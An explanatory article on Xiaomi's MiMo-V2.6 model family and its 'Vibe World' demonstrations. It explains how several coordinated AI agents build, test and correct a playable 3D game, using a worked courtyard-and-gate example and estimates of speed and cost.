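# Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and the building of playable 3D worlds by several AI agents

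## What MiMo-V2.6 is and what it means for agents to build a 3D world

MiMo-V2.6 is a family of large language models from Xiaomi, a Chinese manufacturer of phones, home appliances and electric cars. Xiaomi released it on 21 September 2026 (22 September in Beijing) and put the trained models online for anyone to download. It also demonstrated a capability it calls "Vibe World", in which MiMo-V2.6 turns a user's text, image or video into a 3D environment that a person can move around and play in. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) describes the demonstration as the work of several coordinated agents, which build the scene, write the code that makes it respond, inspect the resulting picture and go back to improve it.

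A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Turning that text into a courtyard with a gate that opens takes a good deal of other software, which matters as much to Vibe World as the model does.

### The MiMo line up to V2.6

On 18 March 2026 Xiaomi released two models. MiMo-V2-Pro, the larger one, had about a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could take in a million tokens at once. MiMo-V2-Omni accepted images and sound as well as text, but could take in only 256,000 tokens. The Decoder's *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents, robots, and voice* reproduces company footage of a 3D tower defence game, with waves of enemies and explosions, that V2-Pro made from a single prompt. In its announcement of V2-Omni, Xiaomi wrote that the model for now "works alone", and that the team wanted several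 instances of it to break up complex goals and coordinate their actions.

The V2.5 models followed in April. The standard one had 310 billion parameters, image and audio understanding, and the million-token input. V2.5-Pro kept the trillion-parameter size. According to Franzen, Xiaomi trained it for what the company called "harness awareness", the ability to manage its memory and context over hundreds or thousands of steps inside someone else's software. In June, Xiaomi released *MiMo Code*, an open-source program that lets a model write and run software from the command line. It already had one agent starting others.

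V2.6 comes in a Pro version and a smaller, cheaper Flash version, and Xiaomi also sells access to a faster Pro called UltraSpeed. *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), from the Chinese AI outlet 新智元, reported that the pretrained base and parameter count had not changed since V2.5, and that the gains came from further training, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. The more useful change for building 3D worlds may be that V2.6-Pro is both Xiaomi's largest model and its image-and-sound model, which were separate products in March. The same model can now write a long program and then look at a screenshot of what the program draws.

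### What goes in and what comes out

Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses about 42 billion of them for any given token. 雷峰网's *深度拆解 MiMo-V2.6*, a technical breakdown from a Chinese technology site, explains that many of the network's layers hold 384 alternative blocks, known as experts, and the model sends each token through only 8 of them. The model also limits attention, the mechanism by which it relates one part of its input to another. In 60 of the 70 layers, attention covers only the nearest 128 tokens, while in the other 10 it covers the whole input. Both choices reduce the computation needed for long sessions, in which an agent may read thousands of lines of code and then work for an hour on a small part of them. Flash follows the same approach with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active.

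Both versions have a context of a million tokens, which is the amount of material the model can take into account at once. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis equates that to about 1,500 printed pages in *MiMo-V2.6-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Xiaomi calls the model "omnimodal" because it accepts text, images, video and audio. Smaller networks called encoders turn pictures and sound into a form the language model can process. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (Dotson, 2026) puts Pro's vision encoder at 681 million parameters, a very small fraction of the whole model.

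Xiaomi published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, modify and sell the model without paying the company. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains Pro, Flash and a 9-billion-parameter model that the company distilled from the series. The page lists Pro at 524 billion parameters and Flash at 159 billion, about half the official figures, probably because the files pack two parameters into each stored number. Pro is much too big for a home computer, so most people who try it will use a paid service.

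The output side is much narrower, and Artificial Analysis lists text as Pro's only output modality. *Move over, Claude and ChatGPT* (Mehta, 2026) reports that MiMo-V2.6 can build games, make models for the 3D program Blender, control a robot arm and compose music. The model has to do all of this by writing text that another program carries out. Blender, for instance, accepts Python scripts. V2-Omni had worked this way in March, when Xiaomi asked it for a 15-second promotional video with sound effects. The model wrote code that animated four scenes and code that synthesised the audio, and ordinary software turned both into a video file.

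MiMo-V2.6 makes a 3D world by writing code and calling tools. The code can compute shapes directly, such as a stretched box for a wall or a cylinder for a column, and a few lines can repeat either a hundred times. A tool call can fetch a finished object from a library or have a different neural network make one. Ning, Ye and colleagues, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) and Tencent, used neural networks to build the object library for *VibeWorlding* (2026). One model drew a picture of each object, and another turned the picture into a 3D shape. They started with 3,148 object concepts and kept 2,616 usable objects after discarding errors such as a desk lamp generated in place of a street lamp.

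### Agents, subagents and the harness

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software sends the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to save a file called courtyard.js with certain contents. The software saves the file, adds the outcome (success or an error message) to the record of the conversation, and calls the model again with the longer record. Xiaomi stresses that the model keeps nothing between calls and that all continuity comes from the software.

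Ning and colleagues write the same loop as a formula, for agents that furnish 3D worlds:

(τᵢ, aᵢ) = π(q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, oᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the user's request and π is the model. At turn i, the model uses every earlier thought, action and observation to produce a thought τᵢ and an action aᵢ, which consists of one or more tool calls. The observation o is whatever the software returns, which in their system includes a written list of where everything is and pictures of the world from the front, back, left, right and above. The loop ends when the model makes no further tool call.

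A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and gives one part of a larger task. For the courtyard, a main agent might have one subagent model the gate and another program the character's movement, then fit the results together. Each subagent would have its own conversation history, so error messages from the movement code would not clutter the work on the gate. The same model can run all the agents, with different instructions and context for each. MiMo Code has a subagent whose only job is to record the state of the work at intervals while the main agent continues.

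The harness is the software around the model: its instructions, tools, memory and control flow. The V2-Omni demonstrations used OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The model received the screen's contents and chose an action, and OpenClaw clicked, typed and returned the new state. A harness for 3D work has more to track. In *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026), a system for building simulated worlds through conversation, the harness holds the shared state of the world and a log of edits, and passes the agent's requests to specialised tools. The system works with either OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI as the agent.

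As 雷峰网 points out, harnesses differ in their instructions, tool definitions and the way they organise context, so the same model can behave differently from one harness to another. A good 3D world in a demonstration is therefore evidence about the model and harness together. Someone who downloads MiMo-V2.6-Pro gets only the model, and has to find or write a harness before it can build anything.

### The parts of a small 3D game

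Suppose the user asks for a very small game. A character starts at one end of a walled courtyard and wins by crossing it and opening the gate at the far end.

The scene consists of the ground, walls, gate and character, with their materials and positions, plus the lights and the camera. Ning and colleagues define a 3D world as a set of entries (m, pos, rot, sca), where m is an object and the rest give its position, rotation and scale. For example, the gate might be gate_01 at position (0, 0, 20), twenty metres from the starting point, unrotated and at its original size. Their definition leaves out lights, cameras and what happens in the world. The five tools in their system fetch, add, rotate, move and delete objects, so an agent could use them to build a good-looking courtyard whose gate never opens.

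Opening the gate takes interaction logic, the code that decides how the world responds to the player. One rule might swing the gate through ninety degrees over one second and declare the game won when the player presses E with the character within two metres of the gate. Another stops the character from walking through walls. Rules like this usually rely on collision shapes, simple invisible boxes that stand in for the detailed objects, because checking a box takes much less computation than checking every surface of a carved gate.

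The game loop runs all this, typically sixty times a second. On each pass it reads the keyboard, moves the character by speed multiplied by elapsed time, checks for collisions and applies the rules. A character who walks at three metres a second moves five centimetres per pass, so crossing the courtyard takes a little under seven seconds, or about 400 passes. At the end of each pass the renderer works out which surfaces the camera can see and what colour each pixel should be, producing the picture the player sees, called the rendered output. Game engines and graphics libraries supply a renderer, so an agent rarely has to write one, but it must use it correctly.

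Different mistakes have to be found in different ways. If the agent sets the wrong height for the gate, the gate hangs half a metre above the ground. The program runs without an error, but a screenshot shows the fault. If the agent swings the visible gate open but forgets to move its collision box, the screenshot looks right, but an invisible barrier blocks the player. A person or program has to play the game to find that mistake. A system of this kind therefore needs to run its own work and look at the result, and even that may not be enough.

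### The other route: world models

A world model, in the sense used here, is a neural network that generates each new frame from the recent frames and the player's latest input, without game code. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text prompt into a world that a user can explore at 24 frames a second. Oasis, which the start-up Decart released in 2024, imitates the game Minecraft by generating frames in the same way.

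Companies also use the term "world model" more broadly. 财新网's *从边玩边创作到3D建模 世界模型在游戏场景加速落地* (2026), a Chinese business report on world models in gaming, lists the start-ups of Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the developers. Each raised a billion dollars in early 2026. LeCun has long argued against predicting pixels. The report also describes Chinese AI companies turning to games as a market, so the two routes are likely to compete for some of the same customers.

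In the coded game, the courtyard gate is an object with a stored position and state, open or shut. If the player opens it, leaves and comes back, it is still open, because nothing in the program has changed it. A basic world model doesn't store that state, so the gate stays open only as long as the network retains enough information about the past to draw it that way. Early players of Oasis could turn around and find a different landscape behind them. Genie 3 does far better, though Google DeepMind said at launch that its worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes.

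Code is better suited to exact rules for the same reason. A program can require three keys to open a gate in one line, and a test can confirm that two keys are not enough. A world model must have learned something that behaves like counting. Code is also easier to edit. A developer can make the gate taller by changing a number, without altering the rest of the courtyard, whereas a new prompt to a world model may change things that nobody asked it to.

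Code also has consistency problems, particularly when several agents write it. If one subagent measures in metres and another in centimetres, a gate can end up a hundred times too large. Visual richness is also harder to achieve with code. A world model gets wet stone, moving leaves and dust in the evening light from the video in its training data. A coding agent must obtain or specify each of them, so a courtyard of plain boxes is by far the easiest thing for it to build.

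During play, a world model also has to run a large network for every frame. The coded courtyard is an ordinary program, and it will run on a laptop without MiMo-V2.6 unless the agent has built in calls to a language model.

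## What Xiaomi demonstrated in September 2026

Xiaomi showed its game worlds in the post that announced MiMo-V2.6. Dotson lists Blender modelling, "embodied simulation" and work with video and music among the other things shown. Mehta presents Vibe World as Xiaomi's showcase for 3D spatial reasoning, the ability to work out where things are and how they fit together. Launch coverage describes two game worlds, though they may be the same one. Two earlier examples from Xiaomi's desktop program are better documented because Xiaomi published the prompts.

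### The inputs

The model accepts text, images, video and audio, but neither Mehta nor Franzen's summary of the demonstration lists audio as a starting point for a world.

The details the agents have to invent depend on the kind of input. A sentence about a walled courtyard with a gate at the far end specifies the objects and perhaps a rule, but not the colour of the stone. A photograph shows the colour, but the agents still have to guess the depth of the courtyard, what the back of the gate looks like and what should happen there. A video shot while walking around would show more sides. Footage of somebody playing an existing game could also show rules, such as a gate that opens when the character comes close.

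A user who supplies an image or video may want a close copy or a new scene in the same style. A copy of a particular courtyard is easy to check against the photograph, while judging a new courtyard in the same style is mostly a matter of taste. The coverage does not identify a source image or video for either game world. Text is the only input with documented examples, and those come from the desktop program.

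### What the agents did

The four activities in Franzen's one-sentence summary (constructing scenes, implementing interaction logic, inspecting the rendered output and refining the result) differ in how much a viewer can confirm. A clip of the finished world is good evidence of scene construction. It is evidence of interaction logic only if somebody plays in the world, and then only for the rules that come up. It doesn't show inspection or refinement, because a city that came out right at the first attempt would look the same as one that agents had corrected ten times. To confirm them, an outsider would need the screenshots the agents took and the code before and after each change.

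It is just as hard to tell from outside what using several agents contributed, because one agent working for longer could write the same program. Franzen's summary mentions "multiple agents" but doesn't give their number or roles. Xiaomi has since claimed that the model can coordinate several agents in general. IT之家's *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026), a news item on the model's arrival in the WorkBuddy app on 20 October, lists division of labour among agents as one of the model's abilities, but does not describe how Xiaomi's team divided the work on a game world.

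### The sand-coloured city

新智元 describes an interactive 3D open world, which the player can explore freely, in the style of an ancient Middle Eastern city. Pyramids and minarets stand on the skyline. Closely packed, sand-coloured houses with uneven roofs and wooden scaffolding fill the view in front of them. The outlet reported a steady frame rate and no obvious clipping (objects passing through one another) as the camera moved in and out.

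新智元's passage on the city mentions no character, controls or goal, and doesn't give the prompt, so "interactive" could mean several things. At minimum, the user could view the city from any angle by dragging the mouse. Letting a player walk through it would also require a character, gravity and collision shapes for the walls and roofs. A game would also need a goal and usually a way to fail. A moving camera is consistent with any of these, but also with a camera path that the agents wrote in advance.

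The article shows the city in an animated image 550 pixels wide. Such animations usually play at well under 60 frames a second, so a program that slowed from 60 to 30 would look much the same. Small faults, such as a door hanging a few centimetres above the street, would be hard to spot at that size.

新智元 also credits the model with planning the scene's structure, the reuse of objects and the rendering load together. Reuse matters a great deal in a city. Suppose a city has 4,000 houses of 500 triangles each. A program that treats every house as a separate object must store two million triangles and send the graphics card 4,000 drawing instructions for each frame. With instancing, the program stores one house and a list of 4,000 positions, and a single instruction draws all the copies. Twenty different house designs would need only twenty instructions. The picture can look the same either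 way, so one would have to read the code to tell which method the agents used.

The subject suits a system that builds shapes from code. A flat-roofed house is a box with smaller, darker boxes for windows, a pyramid has four triangular faces, and scaffolding is a lattice of thin bars. 新智元 praises the unity of the city's style, which is probably easier to achieve with a few shapes and one range of colours than in a forest or a modern shopping street. The unity would be more impressive if the agents instead took finished houses from a library, because they would have had to choose ones that matched.

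### The game likened to Prince of Persia

According to the subheading of Mehta's article, MiMo-V2.6-Pro can produce a "Prince of Persia clone" in a few minutes. Prince of Persia is a series of action games, begun in 1989, whose hero runs, jumps and climbs through palaces full of traps and fights with a sword. The article includes a video, but in the text Mehta covers Vibe World only in general terms and does not describe any jumping, climbing or fighting.

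This may well be the sand-coloured city. The setting fits, and the two articles appeared within a day of each other, soon after the launch. But neither outlet makes the connection, and Xiaomi may have shown two different worlds.

The likeness may also be limited to the architecture. The gameplay would be much harder to reproduce. In the later 3D games, for instance, the hero can run along a wall, which requires code to detect a wall beside the character, weaken gravity for about a second, play a matching animation and return control to the player at the right moment. Climbing requires ledges that the program can identify. An agent could build a palace that looks convincing but supports none of these moves.

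The only figure for time is "a few minutes". Franzen reports that Artificial Analysis measured Pro's output speed at roughly 134 tokens a second. At that speed, one agent could produce about 40,000 tokens in five minutes. That is about 4,000 lines of code, at around ten tokens a line, if the agent did nothing but write. In practice it would spend some of those tokens on reasoning and tool calls, and some of the time waiting for the program to run.

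A small game fits into that allowance, but several rounds of inspection and repair would barely fit. Four agents working in parallel could produce 160,000 tokens in the same five minutes. At Xiaomi's price of $0.87 per million output tokens, this would cost about 14 cents, before any charge for input. UltraSpeed would also help, since 新智元 gives its normal speed as 500 tokens a second, enough for one agent to write 150,000 tokens in five minutes. At the UltraSpeed price that Dotson gives, $8.70 per million, the output would cost about $1.30. The claim is therefore plausible for a modest game, but these costs are estimates from list prices, and Xiaomi may have spent a different amount.

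### Objects in Blender and a robot arm

The model can also build objects and scenes in Blender from a written description or a reference picture. The example in 新智元 is a pickup truck in wireframe, a style that draws only the edges of a shape. The truck turns and changes colour. Its body, wheel spokes, chassis rails and cargo-bed panels are all procedural geometry, meaning that code computes their shapes. According to 新智元, the parts fit together tightly as the truck turns.

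Rotation is a reasonable test of spatial accuracy. A wheel that floats half a metre out from its axle can look attached from the side, and the gap is visible only when the truck turns to face the viewer. But a wireframe doesn't need convincing paint or glass. The truck also doesn't have to drive, so the demonstration supports the claim about building scenes much more than the claim about making them playable.

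In the robot demonstration, the model used feeds from several cameras to control a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed arm common in research laboratories. One picture isn't enough to determine how far away an object is, but with two cameras in known positions, a cup can be located where their lines of sight to it cross. Dotson's phrase "embodied simulation" suggests that the arm existed only in software, though Mehta doesn't specify and gives no task or success rate. As with the game worlds, the model has to judge a 3D layout from flat pictures and then act on its judgement.

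### The earlier examples in MiMo Desktop

On 8 September, thirteen days before it released V2.6, Xiaomi announced an invitation-only test of MiMo Desktop, a program that takes a request in ordinary language and any files the user adds, and returns finished work such as slides, web pages or 3D models. Testers could use two unreleased models, MiMo-X-Pro-Preview and MiMo-X-Flash-Preview. Xiaomi described them only as a new generation, but they were probably early versions of V2.6, given the date and the pairing of Pro with Flash. Xiaomi said it had optimised them for 3D generation and collaboration between agents, among other things.

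One example is a 3D web page. Xiaomi asked for a castle with switchable light shows, a Ferris wheel and a carousel, surrounded by auroras, all in one HTML file with "a highly aesthetic and premium feel". The prompt specifies no character or goal, and the only user action it includes is switching the lights. It leaves the speed of the rides and the shape of the castle to the model.

An HTML file is a web page that a browser can open directly. The single-file rule makes large ready-made 3D models awkward to include, so the castle most likely consists of shapes the code computes, such as cylinders for the towers and cones for their roofs. A carousel is also simple to program. The code places a dozen horses at equal angles around a circle, turns the circle a little on each pass of the game loop, and moves each horse up and down.

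The other example is closer to a game. Xiaomi asked for football played in mud by an off-road truck with special actions such as jumping and boosting, in the style of SnowRunner, a game about driving heavy vehicles over difficult ground. The prompt specified three.js, a JavaScript library for drawing 3D graphics in a browser. Three.js has no physics engine, so the agent has to write the physics or add a second library. It must decide how much the mud slows the wheels, how the ball bounces, and what happens when a truck hits the ball at full speed. The prompt does not mention opponents, a score or the length of a match, and Xiaomi's text does not describe how the finished game plays.

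Xiaomi had published a much more detailed prompt in March, on its page for MiMo-V2-Pro. It specified explosions and flames, waves of enemies, several stages of increasing difficulty, score and health displays, controls to pause and restart, and the use of either three.js or a similar library, Babylon.js. This is probably the prompt for the tower defence game in the company's footage. The person who wrote it had already done a good part of the game design, whereas the model had to supply most of the castle's design itself. The coverage of the sand-coloured city doesn't include a prompt, so readers can't tell whether the city came from a single sentence or a five-page design document.

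MiMo Desktop displays such pages inside the conversation, where the user can click on them, operate them and ask for changes without installing any development tools. The user can also select one element of a page and describe a change, and the program regenerates only that part. Xiaomi's worked example of this is a slide presentation. Partial editing may work less well in 3D, because a browser normally treats a whole 3D scene as one element. A click on the carousel would select the castle too unless the program has another way to tell them apart. The program keeps every version, so the user can go back if a change makes things worse.

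This kind of refinement depends on a person who looks at the result and asks for something better. In Franzen's summary of Vibe World, MiMo itself inspects and refines the result. MiMo Desktop can do some of this too, since it can operate a browser and check the main interactions of a page it has made. For the castle, that might mean pressing the light show button and confirming that the lights change.

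The program can also divide work among agents. In the notes for the first version, dated 1 September, Xiaomi (2026) described a "Smart Router" that classifies a task by type and difficulty, then chooses a model, a harness and specialised agents for it. For everyday tasks, the router favours the faster and cheaper model. A week later, Xiaomi added that a large task can go to separate agents for research, planning, execution and review. Several sessions can also form a team and exchange messages, while each keeps its own memory and workspace. A castle in one HTML file is a fairly small job, so a single agent may have built it.

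In early September, then, MiMo Desktop had general versions of everything in Franzen's summary. It could plausibly be the software behind Vibe World, but Dotson also lists MiMo Code and Xiaomi's AI Studio as places to use V2.6, and the company may have used something internal. The choice of software could matter a good deal. Franzen reports on HarnessX, a Xiaomi research framework that rewrites the harness during the work. Xiaomi found that it raised scores by an average of 14.5 percentage points across 15 pairings of model and benchmark, with no change to the models.

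### What is known about how Xiaomi made them

The most important missing detail is probably the number of failed attempts. If the system produced a city worth showing once in every ten attempts, a team that tried twenty times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰), while a user who tried once would have a 10% chance. The team's clip would be genuine, but most users would be disappointed with their own results. Undisclosed human help could mislead viewers in a similar way, since a programmer can repair a stuck gate or a missing collision box in a few minutes and leave no sign of it in the video.

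The code would settle several of these points by showing which engine the games use, where their objects came from and what their rules are. On release day, Xiaomi's Hugging Face collection held no games or game code. Mehta reports that Xiaomi also released more than 7,000 reinforcement learning environments, but does not mention the Vibe World games among them.

In the table, "not found" leaves open that Xiaomi has published the fact somewhere, for instance in its technical report.

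| | Vibe World, 21–22 September | Castle and truck football, 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | MiMo-V2.6; Mehta credits Pro with the game likened to Prince of Persia | Not found; testers had two preview models |
| Number of agents | "Multiple", according to Franzen | Not found |
| Roles of agents | Not found | Research, planning, execution and review for large tasks; not found for these two |
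| Harness | Not found | MiMo Desktop |
| Game engine or library | Not found | three.js requested for truck football; not found for the castle |
| Source of 3D assets | Not found | Not found |
| Prompts | Not found | Published |
| Number of rounds | Not found | Not found |
| Time | "A few minutes", according to Mehta | Not found |
| Cost | Not found | Not found; preview models were free to testers within a quota |
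| Failed attempts | Not found | Not found |
| Human help | Not found | Not found; the program lets users request changes |
| Download of game or code | Not found; none in the Hugging Face collection on release day | Not found |

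## How several agents build, run and correct a game

The launch coverage names what the agents in Vibe World do, but not how they do it. Xiaomi's documentation for MiMo Desktop and MiMo Code, its two agent programs, fills some of the gaps, though it describes those programs and not Vibe World. For the rest, one has to go by how systems of this kind generally work. Most of them run some version of this loop:

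```
spec  = write_specification(request)   # text, image or video
parts = divide(spec)                   # who builds what, shared conventions
build all parts in parallel            # scene and interaction logic
repeat at most max_rounds times:
    game   = join(parts)
    log    = run(game)                 # error messages, speed
    images = capture(game)             # screenshots or video
    trace  = play(game)                # what happened when a player acted
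    faults = compare(spec, log, images, trace)
    if faults is empty: stop
    for each fault: assign it to one agent, which changes its part
```

Language models do the writing, dividing, building and comparing. Ordinary software runs the game and takes the pictures, and either can do the playing.

### From a request to a specification

Take the courtyard game again, with one addition. The gate is now locked, and the key lies on a terrace that the player reaches by a staircase. The main agent might turn this request into four statements that somebody could check:

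1. A staircase leads from the ground to a terrace three metres up.
2. The player can climb the staircase and pick up the key.
3. The gate stays shut for a player without the key.
4. With the key, pressing E within two metres of the gate opens it and wins the game.

The main agent chose the three metres and the E key, which the user hadn't specified. It needs to write these choices down, because otherwise each subagent would make its own and a three-metre terrace could end up with a two-metre staircase.

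If the request is an image or video, the specification should also separate what the agent can see from what it has guessed. Otherwise a reviewer may later report a fault when a builder has only made a different guess.

Xiaomi writes that MiMo Desktop works out the user's goal and breaks the task down before it calls any tools. Neither Xiaomi nor the coverage of Vibe World mentions a written specification. Many agent systems use one because subagents with separate memories need a common document to work from, but Xiaomi's team may have worked without one.

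### Splitting the work

Suppose five agents build the courtyard. The main agent writes the specification, combines the parts and assigns corrections. A scene agent places everything and sets up the lights and camera. An object agent makes the staircase, the key and the gate, including the code that swings the gate open. A player agent programs movement and picking things up. The fifth agent reviews the result.

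These agents also need interfaces, which are agreements about how one part connects to another. The main agent's list might specify that lengths are in metres, the y axis points up, and the objects are named stairs_01, key_01 and gate_01. That list still omits which point of an object its position refers to and the name of the variable that records whether the player has the key.

MiMo Desktop divides a large task by stage of work, with agents for research, planning, execution and review, while the courtyard team mostly divides its work by part of the game. A system can combine the two by running several execution agents at once, each on a different part of the game. Xiaomi writes in its notes for the first version of MiMo Desktop that sessions can share objectives, context and progress, consult each other in different roles, and hand over tasks. It doesn't explain how the agents agree on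 units or names, or say whether the Vibe World team used the same arrangement.

### Building the scene and writing the rules

The object agent makes the staircase from fifteen boxes, each 20 centimetres high, stacked upwards from zero, so the staircase's position refers to its base. The gate is a single box, and in three.js the position of a box refers to its middle. The scene agent treats every object like the gate. It sets the three-metre staircase's position to a height of 1.5 metres, which would be correct for its middle, and this leaves the bottom step 1.5 metres above the ground.

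Meanwhile, the player agent writes a rule that sets `player.hasKey` to true when the character touches the key. The object agent gives the gate a rule that checks `player.has_key`, which is spelled differently. Each rule makes sense by itself.

Franzen's summary includes both steps but doesn't give their order. Agents can write the rules while others are still building the scene, as in this case, or wait until the scene is finished and use its actual positions. Waiting takes longer but leaves fewer ways for the rules not to match the scene.

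### Running the game and inspecting it

The harness opens the game in a browser or game engine, often without a visible window, and collects error messages. These usually reveal a missing file or a call to a function that doesn't exist within seconds, without the need for an image. The harness then moves the camera to a chosen position, saves the frame as an image and adds it to the reviewer's context.

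Some flaws are easier to see from certain angles. A floating staircase looks almost the same from directly above as one that stands on the ground, apart from its shadow, but the gap beneath it is obvious from the side. A harness can use a fixed set of views or let the reviewer choose where to look next.

Video also shows movement, but ten seconds at 60 frames a second is 600 pictures, so software normally gives the reviewer only a sample. At one frame a second, the reviewer would see the gate shut and then open, but would probably miss a wall that flickers for a tenth of a second.

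The reviewer compares the pictures with the specification, and with the user's own image if there is one. Dotson points out that V2.6 can take source code, screenshots and reference images in the same session, so an agent that notices a fault can go straight to the code that caused it. For a close copy, software can also measure how similar two pictures are. 新智元 reports that Xiaomi relied mainly on such measures to grade copies in training, while for open-ended designs it checked basic rules and then compared several attempts. In 3D, the agents would have to match the camera to the photograph before measuring similarity, because a small shift in the view changes nearly every pixel.

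Franzen mentions inspecting the rendered output in his summary, but does not specify the number of views, whether video is used, or the choice of reviewer. MiMo Desktop's browser checks would also work on a three.js game with fairly simple controls, since such a game is a web page.

Playing a game is harder for an agent than pressing a button on a web page, because the game keeps running while the agent decides what to do. At 51 tokens a second, a 100-token reply takes about two seconds. A character walking at three metres a second covers six metres in that time, and may be well past a gate before the agent decides to stop. Harnesses avoid this by pausing the game between decisions, or by having the agent write the whole sequence of key presses in advance.

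### Two rounds of correction

In the first round, the courtyard game starts without an error. The side view shows a gap of a metre and a half under the staircase, and the top step rises the same distance above the terrace. The reviewer reports that the first statement in the specification fails.

A script also tries to play the game. It walks the character to the staircase, but the top of the lowest step is now 1.7 metres above the ground and the character can't climb it. The script never reaches the key, so this round doesn't test the gate. The main agent assigns the staircase problem to the scene agent, which changes one number, the height, from 1.5 to 0.

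In the second round, the screenshots look fine from every side. A system that relied on them alone would stop here and deliver a game that nobody can win. The script moves the player up the stairs to touch the key, which disappears from the terrace as it should. It then moves the player to the gate and presses E. In the log, the gate's angle is zero degrees both before E is pressed and two seconds later, although the specification implies that it should change.

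There is still no error message, because reading an undefined property in JavaScript returns `undefined`, which a condition treats as false. The gate's rule therefore treats every player as lacking the key. The main agent compares the two pieces of code, finds that they spell the property differently, and tells the object agent to change `has_key` to `hasKey`.

The harness then runs every check again, including the ones that passed before. The gate now stays shut without the key and opens with it, so the loop ends. A cruder repair that deleted the condition would have opened the gate for everybody, and the third statement would have failed.

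Xiaomi hasn't described how Vibe World assigns corrections. Partial regeneration, as in MiMo Desktop, would suit repairs like these, because rewriting the whole courtyard to change one number would be wasteful and risky.

### Why pictures catch the staircase and can miss the gate

A screenshot records the state of the game at one moment. One taken at the start can show that the staircase is in the wrong place, but it can't show the gate's fault, because the gate is supposed to be shut then and the fault appears only when a player with the key presses E.

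Two versions of the courtyard, one with the correct spelling and one without, would produce identical opening screenshots. The reviewer couldn't tell them apart even with a better vision model, a sharper picture or more camera angles.

Pictures can still catch the fault if somebody takes them during play. One frame from just before the player presses E and another from two seconds after would both show a shut gate, and a reviewer who knew that E had been pressed in between would see the problem. But somebody has to think of picking up the key, walking to the gate and pressing E, and the specification is the obvious place to find those steps.

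Even playing the game can miss the error if the test takes a shortcut. To save time, a tester might put the character beside the gate and set `player.has_key` to true. The gate would open and the test would pass, because the tester had copied the gate's spelling. A test that starts where the player starts and uses only the player's controls avoids this problem but takes longer to run.

Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations to test. The gate should open only if the player has the key, stands close enough and presses E. These three conditions make eight combinations, and ten would make 1,024. Testers of larger games therefore try only the combinations that matter most, and they miss some faults.

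Reading the code is another way to find the gate's fault, and it takes the least work here. A program can also detect the floating staircase without a picture, by computing the lowest point of each object and comparing it with the ground. Pictures are most useful for faults that are hard to put into a rule, such as a courtyard that is too dark or a key that looks like a spoon.

### Deciding when to stop

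The pseudocode stops when the list of faults is empty or the rounds run out. The limit on rounds is necessary because a reviewer told to find faults can nearly always find another, such as stone that is a little too yellow, and the agents could keep spending money on smaller and smaller changes. The limit also protects the user when there is a fault the agents can't repair.

An agent can also stop too early. In its account of MiMo Code, Xiaomi says this is a common failure in long tasks, where the agent sees how much it has already done and announces that it has finished. To prevent this, MiMo Code has a feature called Goal, which independently checks whether the task is complete. Xiaomi also says that its desktop program, when operating other applications, checks the result after key steps, then corrects it or stops. The stopping rule for Vibe World is unknown. In the courtyard, stopping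 too early would mean stopping after the first round of corrections, when everything looks right.

### What several agents gain

The most obvious benefit of using several agents is speed. The staircase, the lighting and the movement code don't depend on each other much, so three agents can work on them at once.

Separate contexts matter more as the game grows. If one agent wrote 800,000 tokens during a job, its output would fill 80% of the million-token window, before counting screenshots and error messages. The software would have to delete or summarise the early material, which might include the original request. If five agents shared the work equally, each would write 160,000 tokens.

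A separate reviewer who receives only the specification and the pictures also lacks the builder's history. The agent that built the staircase has a record full of statements that the staircase leads to the terrace, which may influence how it interprets the screenshot. But if the same model builds and reviews the game, it may have the same blind spots in both roles. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo Code Released and Open-Sourced*, MiMo Code also works with models from other developers, including DeepSeek and Kimi, so a user could have a different model review the game.

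Extra model calls can also be used for competing attempts at the same task. MiMo Code has an experimental setting, Max Mode, that produces several candidate plans and has a judge select the most robust one. Xiaomi found that this improved performance on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, by 10–20% over a single attempt, while using about four to five times the tokens. Those programming tasks have automatic tests, but a judge choosing between five courtyards by looking at them would be less certain of picking the best one.

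### What several agents cost

Both faults in the courtyard came from the division of labour. A single agent writing both the key's rule and the gate's rule would probably have used the same spelling in each. The number of possible mismatches also grows faster than the team, because five agents form ten pairs and ten agents form 45. A shared list of conventions reduces the problem, since each agent has to match one document instead of every other agent, but it only helps with what somebody thought to include.

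Agents can also undo each other's work. If two agents open the same file, change different lines and save, the second save may erase the first agent's change. Separate workspaces, as in MiMo Desktop, prevent this while the agents work, but the conflict then comes up when somebody combines their work.

Agents' repairs can conflict even when they edit different files. To fix the staircase, the scene agent could lower the staircase's position from 1.5 metres to 0, or the object agent could rebuild the staircase so that its position referred to its middle. Either repair works alone, but if both agents make theirs, the staircase sinks 1.5 metres into the ground. The loop therefore assigns each fault to one agent.

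Using several agents also repeats context, because each one needs the specification, the conventions and its own instructions. If these come to 15,000 tokens per agent, five agents read 75,000 in total, and they read them again at every call. At Xiaomi's prices, this costs less than one might expect from the token counts.

### What a run might cost

Xiaomi's *API Pricing*, updated on 18 November 2026, lists overseas prices for V2.6-Pro of $0.435 per million tokens of new input, $0.0036 for cached input and $0.87 for output. Cached input is text at the start of a request that the service has recently processed, so it can reuse the earlier computation. Agents benefit greatly because each call repeats most of the previous one.

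The coverage of Vibe World gives no token counts, so the following estimate is illustrative. Suppose five agents make 400 calls in all, about 80 each. A call has on average 60,000 tokens of input, of which 90% are cached, and produces 2,000 tokens of output. The totals are 24 million input tokens and 0.8 million output tokens, and the bill is:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
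| New input | 2.4 million | $0.435 | $1.04 |
| Cached input | 21.6 million | $0.0036 | $0.08 |
| Output | 0.8 million | $0.87 | $0.70 |
| Total | 24.8 million | | $1.82 |

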